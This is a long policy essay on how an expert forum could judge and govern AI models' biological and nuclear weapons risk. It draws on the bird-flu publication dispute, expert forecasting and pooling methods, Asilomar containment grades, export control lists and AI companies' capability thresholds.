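The experiment used a single, atypical team, however. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and ranked these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's computers and unclassified technical support. A less able team might have a much lower chance of success without AI, which would leave more room for AI to help. A modern version would need several teams of differing ability, some with an AI model and some without.

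The physicists' motives may also have differed from a real government's. They chose a more difficult kind of weapon partly because it was the more interesting problem, and two reviewers noted that a government might care more about quick results. The paid volunteers in the 2026 trials may likewise have been less or more persistent than a committed attacker.

Above all, the experiment left out the hardest part, because the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and fissile material, and they built nothing. An appendix to the report estimated that the plants to produce the material would cost about $60 million at 1960s prices, and need several hundred staff and about $10 million a year to run. The experiment also did not test the manual skill needed to turn a design into a device. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts,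 and that real understanding was much harder to pass on.

A chatbot that explained weapon design to a terrorist group may therefore not remove the obstacle that stops them. Selden said decades later that a terrorist group could possibly build a weapon, but only if it was very technically capable and well resourced. The same explanation could be more dangerous if a state that already has the material received it, because design and engineering would be among its few remaining obstacles. An expert reviewing a nuclear finding needs to know which of these users the developer has in mind before judging whether the finding matters.

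## Reaching a verdict when experts disagree

Experts who accept the same threat model can still disagree about whether to restrict an AI model, because they differ on how likely the danger is or how much risk to accept. A forum would have to give the developer usable advice before the model's release date despite that disagreement. A US government advisory board faced a similar problem in 2011 and 2012, when two papers on bird flu divided its members.

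### The bird-flu papers

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005, partly in response to the anthrax letters of 2001. Its members included biologists, physicians, lawyers and security specialists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, ran it. The board mostly wrote guidelines for dual-use research, but NIH occasionally asked it to review a paper before publication.

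The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Two teams with NIH funding had modified the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

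On October 12, 2011, eight board members began receiving the papers by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The government had asked the board to assess how someone might misuse the findings, weigh the risks and benefits of publishing them, and recommend what to do. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined them. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the members spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanged hundreds of emails, and talked for more than 24 hours on conference calls.

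On November 21 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Approved scientists and health officials would get those details separately. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. Its acting chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, later told the Senate that the members had unanimously opposed full publication but had split over recommending redacted papers instead (Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*). The government passed the advice to the authors and journals, who did not have to follow it. The journal editors would consider redacting the papers only if the government found a way to share the missing details with the people who needed them.

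The World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 people in Geneva in February 2012, and they reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, editors from both journals and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. The WHO's report, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), calls redaction "not viable" for these papers. The methods were well known, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, and nobody could quickly build a secure system for sharing the details worldwide. The group preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety. Keim and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, did not support that conclusion, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*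 (2012).

Most participants in the Geneva meeting were academic flu researchers. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that having so many scientists would tend to bias such a group against restrictions, as would the WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement on sharing virus samples. The group's practical objection to redaction could still be right, and the US government soon came to share it.

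NIH then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers on March 29 and 30. Eighteen voting members took part while about 60 officials and others watched. The members read the papers in silence for two hours, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

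NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, because the modified viruses did not seem both highly virulent and able to spread through the air. They also expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority thought Fouchier's virus seemed as virulent as the natural strain it came from, and that the paper would be immediately useful to an attacker. They doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the findings soon.

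In April the government accepted the board's advice, and both papers appeared in full within about two months.

### What changed, and what the board lacked

The board reversed its stance partly because the revised paper cleared up a misunderstanding, making it plain that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die. Fouchier said the original had included this information, though less explicitly. Keim suspected that the board would have voted against the papers again if they had come back unrevised, according to *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* (Yong, 2012). The misunderstanding had lasted for months, partly because Fouchier did not feel free to discuss the details in public while the paper was under review. A forum could avoid some of this by having its experts question a developer's engineers before giving advice.

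But the clarification did not settle the matter. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) reports that the modified virus, like the natural strain, killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. A member could find this reassuring or take it as a sign that the virus had lost none of its virulence.

The board also had new information that was not in the papers. Unpublished evidence about wild viruses made the research look more useful. Intelligence officials gave many members the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences. A new US policy on risky research, issued on the first day of the meeting, reassured Keim that officials would watch the next experiments more closely.

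By then the board had also lost its preferred option, selective sharing. NIH director Francis Collins had told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out a system for it any time soon, so they could recommend only full publication or none. Keim and several others said afterward that they would still have preferred to control access to some of the data, so the 12 members who voted for publication did not necessarily all think the details were harmless.

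AI developers can offer this middle option more easily, because they can give approved users access to a hosted model and refuse everyone else. They lose that control if they release a model's weights, the files anyone needs to run a copy.

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that officials had designed the meeting to produce the result it did (CIDRAP News, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, 2012). Osterholm directs the center that publishes CIDRAP News. He wrote that the experts who judged how easily others could repeat the work did similar research and had a stake in the outcome. He also called the classified briefing nearly useless because it ignored the danger of careless or rogue scientists.

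Amy Patterson of NIH rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week early and had not commented, that the board's own members were impartial experts, and that many had found the briefing thorough. The briefing is still secret, so outsiders can't judge the dispute over it. But another dissenter, the microbiologist David Relman, also felt that the process was unbalanced and said he had too little time to assess new data that no other scientists had reviewed.

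Osterholm's point about interested experts matters for an AI forum because the people who know most about testing models for biological risk often work for developers or get money from them. In the board's case, NIH had funded the flu research, ran the board and funded some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the possible effect on his funding had crossed his mind, but said he had voted according to his conscience. In July 2014 officials dismissed 11 of the board's 23 members by email, and two of them told Reuters they had had no warning (Begley and Morgan, 2014). The dismissals may have had nothing to do with the flu vote, but a forum will have trouble persuading people that it is independent if its host can remove half its experts at once.

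The board had general guidelines for weighing risks and benefits, but no agreed line at which a paper became too dangerous to publish. In its November 2012 draft report, it named four warning signs for flu research: the work makes a virus more harmful, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. A paper might not need to show all four. The board acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments."

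### A forecast that events overtook

The bird-flu experts judged finished experiments. A forum on AI would also have to judge models that will improve before its next meeting, and experts have a poor record of predicting how fast models will improve.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters," people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked how various levels of AI ability would change the estimate. The median expert said the risk would be 1.5%, five times as high, if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

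Most survey participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. The institute worked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched it by April 2025, months after the survey.

The experts' own reasoning implied that the estimated risk should then have risen to about 1.5%. But when the institute later asked 77 people a similar question, in a survey it began planning in August 2025, the median was again 0.3%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the two groups were different and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, people may overestimate how much a future test result would alarm them. Some may also have learned that a high score on the test means less than they had thought.

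The jump to 1.5% does not isolate the effect of virology knowledge, because an expert who imagines AI passing the test years early may also imagine it improving quickly at everything else.

A panel that had planned its work around these forecasts would have left the subject until about 2030. Even without a forecast, a panel that met every March would have first discussed o3's result 11 months late. It could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance which test results require an emergency meeting and assigning a few members to watch for them. These results should probably trigger a review, not an automatic restriction, because a test score doesn't show how much easier an attack has become.

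The panel would also need to say which protections it assumed in reaching its verdict. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. If a government later dropped the screening rule, a verdict that relied on it would be out of date even though the model had not changed.

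### Collecting and combining estimates

A vote shows which side each expert is on but not how far apart the sides are. Twelve members who put a danger at 1.9% and six who put it at 2.1% could split 12 to 6, and so could two groups that differ by a factor of a hundred. *Structured elicitation* collects the estimates themselves, in steps that keep the loudest or most senior person from deciding the result. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. A forum might use these steps:

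1. Each expert privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates and reasons, without names.
3. The experts discuss the reasons, then privately revise their estimates.
4. The facilitator combines the final estimates, perhaps giving more weight to people whose past estimates proved accurate.

The question has to be precise enough that every expert interprets it the same way. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague. A much better question would be "Would at least 20 of 100 beginners with this model complete this laboratory task within eight weeks?", and someone could later check the answer.

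The institute's second survey came close to following these steps. Its 77 participants (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) privately predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with beginners. About three months later, 65 of them saw the results and each other's forecasts, and revised their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the findings in the post *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

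Most participants had expected too much of the beginners and of AI.

| Share of beginners completing the three main tasks | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

After seeing the trial results, 26 people lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved much closer together. The trial may have settled some disagreements, or people may just not have wanted to stand out. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants saw the trial results and the other forecasts at the same time.

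Parry and colleagues also analyzed separately the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results best. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterward, so giving more weight to accurate forecasters would have roughly halved the full group's final estimate.

This is too weak a reason to replace the virologists with forecasters. There were only 17 virologists, they were predicting a single trial, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Accuracy about a laboratory trial may also be poor evidence of accuracy about epidemics, which are too rare for anyone to build up a record of predicting them. A forum will still need specialists to explain why a step is hard, but it may also need other people to turn the explanation into a probability.

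A forum also cannot correct its experts' estimates by moving them all in one direction. AI passed a written test sooner than the experts in the first study expected, but it helped less in the laboratory than those in the second expected.

Some experts will still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. Suppose three of them put the chance that a new model creates a serious danger at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The plain average is 3.7%. The 10% estimate contributes 3.3 points of this, so the other two hardly affect it.

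Another common method is to average the odds geometrically. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The facilitator multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and turns the result back into a probability:

*pooled odds = ∛(0.00100 × 0.0101 × 0.111) ≈ 0.0104*

*pooled probability = 0.0104 / 1.0104 ≈ 1.0%*

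The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three understands the problem but the forum can't tell which, there is a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 10%, and the plain average gives that chance its proper weight. If all three are making rough guesses from the same evidence, their estimates are likely to be wrong by some factor, such as ten times too high or too low, and the geometric method lets those errors cancel out.

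Each method can give one expert too much influence. A single alarmed expert can raise the plain average a great deal, and a single very confident skeptic can lower the geometric result just as much. If the first expert said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the plain average would stay at about 3.7%, but the geometric result would fall to about 0.1%.

### Where to draw the line

To get from a probability to a verdict, the forum has to compare the costs of two mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of a needless restriction (a false alarm) and *M* the cost of a missed danger. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, then restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and releasing it has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

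*p > F / (F + M)*

If a missed danger is 49 times as bad as a needless restriction, then *F* = 1, *M* = 49 and the line is 1/50, or 2%. The three experts' plain average of 3.7% is above the line, so the forum would advise restricting the model. The geometric result of 1.0% is below it, so the forum would advise releasing the model. Only the pooling method differs between the two cases. Weighting can also change the verdict. If the third expert's poor record reduced their weight from a third to a tenth, and the other two shared the rest equally, the plain average would fall to 1.5%, which is below the line.

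A forum should decide how to pool and weight the experts' estimates before anyone sees them. Otherwise, a chair who wants a particular verdict can choose the method and weights that produce it. When the verdict depends on the method, the forum should say so, and the experts might do better to spend their time finding out which stage of the threat model they disagree about.

The verdict depends on *F* and *M* as much as on the probability. If *M* is nine times *F*, the line is 10%, and if it is 999 times *F*, the line is 0.1%. Those two lines span the whole range of the three experts' estimates. A virologist has no special authority on how many delayed vaccine projects would be worth a small reduction in the risk of an epidemic. Sandman made the same point about the WHO meeting, calling "How safe is safe enough?" a question of values for society. The forum's experts could estimate *p* and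 leave *F* and *M* to a government or some other accountable body.

Judging the danger separately from the harm of withholding would also make it easier to see why experts changed their minds. At the second bird-flu meeting, the clarification about ferrets changed the estimated danger, while the warning about political consequences changed the estimated harm of withholding the papers. The vote combined the two judgments, so nobody can tell from it which change mattered more.

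The simple rule has only two choices, like the board's last vote. Suppose the developer can also limit the model to approved users, and that doing so costs a quarter as much as a full restriction if the danger isn't real, and prevents 80% of the harm if it is. With these made-up figures, the expected costs are:

| Choice | If the danger has a 1.0% chance of being real | If it has a 3.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
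| Release to everyone | 0.50 | 1.81 |
| Limit to approved users | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Restrict fully | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Limited access now has the lowest expected loss under either pooling method, so the experts can recommend it without settling their disagreement. It would be a worse choice if attackers could easily pass as approved users.

### Who has to prove what

Panels seldom state a numerical threshold. More often, they presume that something is either safe or dangerous and ask for evidence to the contrary.

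The biosecurity board put the burden of proof on those who saw a danger. It supported open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm soon, or no benefit could justify the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently done the opposite for biology, adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on the International AI Safety Report. Anthropic, for example, turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the company's threshold.

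The same evidence can lead to opposite verdicts under the two burdens of proof. Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, left a wide range of plausible effects, including both no effect and more than a doubling. Given that range, a panel that needs proof of danger would let the model through, while one that needs proof of safety would hold it back.

One argument for requiring proof of danger is that almost no useful model could be proven safe. Keim told the Senate that people could construe all biological research as having bad applications. The evidence that AI increases biological risk has also been thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies and found them early-stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Restrictions based on such evidence would hinder doctors and vaccine researchers for an uncertain benefit.

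Ruling out a danger can also take very large trials. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of beginners could manage a task with a model's help, researchers would need to test about 300 beginners and see none succeed. By the time they finished, the developer would probably have released a newer model.

But proof of danger may never come. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) points out that the data to measure AI's effect on each step of an attack do not exist, so assessments rely on expert judgment. It also argues that nobody should create and test highly dangerous pathogens just to find out how well an AI tool can design them. If so, a panel that insists on direct proof is asking for an experiment it would have to forbid. Requiring proof of danger also gives developers a reason not to look for it. They would have a reason to pay for tests if they had to show that their models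 are safe.

But that developer also has a reason to choose weak tests, since a small trial with easy conditions will rarely find a danger. The panel would need to say how large an effect a test must be able to detect, and someone independent would need to check the results. In a recent example of such a check, SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. SecureBio is not fully independent, because the developers' industry group has supported its work on tests.

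A panel that restricts a model only when danger is more likely than not treats a missed danger as no worse than a needless restriction, which is hard to defend when the danger is an epidemic. If the panel instead releases a model only when it is 99.9% sure the model is safe, it treats a missed danger as 999 times as bad as a needless restriction. That could be reasonable for the worst biological risks, but it would hold back many harmless models.

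The burden of proof could also depend on whether the developer can reverse a release. Osterholm argued for caution about the flu papers because "you can't unring a bell." A developer can't recall model weights once people have downloaded them, so it seems reasonable to ask it to rule out serious danger before publishing them. A company that only hosts its model can add protections or withdraw it later, though it can't take back what users have already learned. For such a model, a panel could accept weaker evidence of safety and require temporary safeguards while testing continues. It would need to set a date for reviewing those safeguards, or they could last indefinitely because nobody had proved them unnecessary.

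## Turning verdicts into lists, thresholds and containment rules

A forum would not have time to examine every new model from scratch. After a few verdicts, it would need general rules that let developers handle new cases without calling a meeting. Biologists have done this by matching classes of experiment to precautions, and export control officials by listing goods that need a license. AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds.

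### Asilomar's grades of risk

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers usually grew the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether a modified strain might escape and spread disease. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

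They had very little evidence about the danger, so they graded experiments by informed guesswork. For example, they were warier of DNA from warm-blooded animals than from cold-blooded ones, because it seemed more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to plan containment as part of every experiment and to match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They described four grades:

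| Grade of risk | Which experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new, but probably no more harmful or harder to treat than the original | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that may release droplets |
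| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, more work in cabinets, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out |
| High | The damage could be severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of all waste and exhaust air |

Scientists could also use "biological containment," growing the DNA in weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The conference advised against a few experiments, including some with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, even under the strictest containment then available.

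NIH had already set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which first met the day after the conference ended. The guidelines that NIH issued in June 1976 turned the grades into four levels of laboratory, P1 to P4, and three levels of weakened bacteria, EK1 to EK3. Scientists could trade one kind of containment for the other, so work with primate DNA, for instance, needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with the safer EK3 bacteria. The guidelines were mandatory only for laboratories with federal funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

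An AI developer can make a similar trade by giving a less restricted model to fewer people. But the biologists had a measurable standard for containment. Bacteria counted as EK2 only if no more than one in 100 million could preserve the new DNA outside laboratory conditions. A developer can measure how often its model refuses dangerous requests, but that rate may fall as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak.

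NIH loosened its guidelines as evidence came in. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into the bacteria, in a maximum-security laboratory, and found that the bacteria infected mice far less easily than the virus itself did. NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and several times after that. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only a local committee's attention.

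NIH could relax the rules because they rested on testable assumptions. A forum should record the assumption behind each of its own rules so that those can be tested and relaxed too. The forum will probably have less time for testing than NIH did, because AI models will keep changing, while *E. coli* stayed the same throughout the years of study.

Critics have objected more to the question the scientists asked than to the grades. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, credits the meeting with providing the model for today's NIH guidelines but calls its broader implications controversial. The organizers concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside the ethics of genetic engineering and its use in weapons. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research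 at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, mostly without scientific training, to review it. After months of hearings, the panel let the research go ahead with a few extra conditions, which suggests outsiders can handle this kind of question if they have the time. NIH added more public members to its own committee in 1978.

Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended the conference and around that time their government was secretly starting a program to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. Containment measures such as air locks don't prevent people in a laboratory from making a weapon on purpose. A forum that includes weapons experts is less likely to overlook deliberate misuse, but it could still frame the question too narrowly if developers ask it only how to release a model safely, not whether to release it.

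### Control lists and the people they catch

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade, so Australia invited other supplier countries to coordinate their export rules. The resulting Australia Group first met in 1985 and now includes 42 countries and the European Union. It has no treaty and no enforcement power.

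The group keeps common lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. When a member proposes a change, technical experts from member governments discuss how useful the item would be for a weapon and how much a control would disrupt legitimate trade. All members have to agree to the change. Each government then writes it into its own export law, and companies need a license to sell the item abroad. Members tell each other when they refuse a license, and consult before approving a sale that another member has refused.

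No list can name everything, so members also use "catch-all" controls. These require a license for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the buyer may want it for a weapon.

The lists can lag well behind the experts' knowledge. Western governments had known since the 1990s about Novichok, a family of Soviet nerve agents, but the group added ingredients for them only in 2020, two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. Secrecy may partly explain the delay, since anyone can learn from the list which ingredients matter.

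The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group that covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology, shows how a list can restrict people it wasn't meant to restrict. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software" to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software that gets past a computer's protections and then extracts data or changes how programs run. The controls applied to the systems for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

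Defenders use much of the same technology. A security researcher who reports a flaw often includes a program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real. If the software's maker was abroad, the researcher might now have needed an export license to warn it.

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the control in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. That year HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal difficulties. The department shelved its proposal, and the United States renegotiated the control with the other members, this time with security researchers advising its delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and they narrowed the control on operating software. The US version took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the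 original decision.

The drafters knew which products they wanted to stop, but they described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. Practitioners could probably have pointed this out quickly. A rule on AI and biology could easily repeat the mistake. For example, restricting any model that helps with "troubleshooting work on dangerous viruses" would also cover vaccine research and possibly the Virology Capabilities Test. A forum's members would include people who do this work, but that would help only if the forum showed them the draft wording before adopting it.

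### Company thresholds

The large developers have written their own rules as thresholds. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | "Tracked": helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
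| Higher threshold | Can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people | "Critical": helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Nuclear weapons | No separate threshold | A research topic without a threshold | Included in both thresholds |
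| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed; company leaders make the final decision on release | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar lower thresholds, which concern known weapons, and their higher thresholds concern new ones. Google DeepMind's higher threshold requires more harm but assumes the same kind of attacker as its lower one. A model that helped only expert, well-funded teams could therefore cross Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher thresholds without clearly crossing either of Google DeepMind's.

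This matters especially for nuclear weapons. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold that includes them, and it applies to groups with low to medium resources, not to a state that already has enriched uranium or plutonium. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and EU law, explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That is a fair reason for a company not to write the threshold alone. Anthropic has a nuclear classifier but no threshold for when a model would need something stronger.

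The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a threshold from rising as chatbots improve, so it can catch a risk that grows in small steps. All three companies may nevertheless consider what competitors do. OpenAI, for example, may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, though it says it would do so publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

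Turning these sentences into a test result takes further choices. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds," scores which suggest that a model may have crossed the line, and weighs them with other evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists that OpenAI released in October, scored 78.3% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, where the indicative threshold is 80%. Because safety training may hide what a model knows, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. That score was 85.0%, so the scoring method decided which side of the threshold the model fell on. Counting refusals as correct seems right for estimating a dangerous ability, but a company that didn't do so could truthfully report that an identical model had scored below the threshold.

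In each case, the company itself decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls Google's section on governance thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgment. OpenAI's advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that decisions about whether its protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one or when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that can automate AI research, so crossing a biological threshold doesn't trigger a review.

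The companies can also change the rules. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and one revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August, after its Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for the release. OpenAI was therefore working out what the rule required while a valuable product waited. Its Critical threshold for biology also requires it to stop development until it has specified safeguards,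 so weapons experts could usefully help to specify them now. Google DeepMind had not reached its own critical level as of July, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

Anthropic has moved away from the Asilomar approach of pairing each grade of risk with a set of precautions. Its earlier policies listed the controls required at each level of ability. It now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. This allows for safeguards not yet invented, but it is harder to check than whether a P3 laboratory had the right equipment, because honest experts can disagree about whether an argument is strong, as Anthropic acknowledges. A forum could supply the agreed judges that such a system needs.

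### From lists of germs to lists of abilities

US rules for dangerous biology began with lists of organisms. Since the 1990s, laboratories that exchange certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, have had to register with the government. A list like this is easy to apply, because scientists usually know which organism they are working with. It works badly when an experiment gives an unlisted organism a dangerous new property. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made mousepox lethal even to many vaccinated mice. No list of human pathogens would have covered the experiment, because mousepox doesn't infect people.

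In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council proposed judging experiments by what they do, and named seven types that deserved review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. The US government's 2012 policy combined this approach with a list of agents, covering federally funded research only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and was likely to have one of seven listed effects. The bird-flu experiments met both conditions, but similar work on a coronavirus would not have, because no coronavirus was on the list.

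The government's May 2024 policy greatly lengthened the list of agents and added a category for pathogens that might cause a pandemic, which it defined by how they were likely to spread and how sick they would make people. It also encouraged, but did not require, institutions to watch for risky computer models in biology.

On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace it within 120 days. The order, which also paused some research funding, defined dangerous research by seven outcomes and listed no agents. The deadline passed in September without a replacement. In the meantime, scientists had to predict whether their work might produce one of the outcomes, which is much harder than looking up an agent's name, and the mousepox team would probably have predicted wrongly.

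AI makes lists of known agents less reliable because it can help design agents that don't resemble any on the list. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and other organizations used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, without making any of them. DNA suppliers' screening software, which looks for known dangerous sequences, missed many of the new versions. The researchers privately warned the software's developers before publishing, so that suppliers could update their screening first. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

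Pannu and colleagues (2025) apply the effects-based approach to AI in *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models*. They argue that scientists' long experience with dual-use research can show which abilities to test for, and that developers should test for them before release. Their list concentrates on abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, such as designing changes that would help a virus spread or escape immunity. Limiting the list to harm on that scale leaves most biological AI unaffected, but it also omits abilities that would matter for a smaller attack, including much of what Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds cover.

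The *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, rates 57 leading tools individually and puts 13 in the highest category of concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could already download them, and restricting them would come too late to have much effect. Governments can use the ratings to decide which tools to look at first, but the ratings will go out of date as new tools appear.

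### What an AI list should name

A list of **models** would be the simplest to enforce. A government could name each model or cover all those trained with more than a set amount of computing power. President Biden's order on AI set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less of it.

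A list that names underlying models would also treat releases alike when they differ in ways that matter. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On the test of weapons-related knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%.

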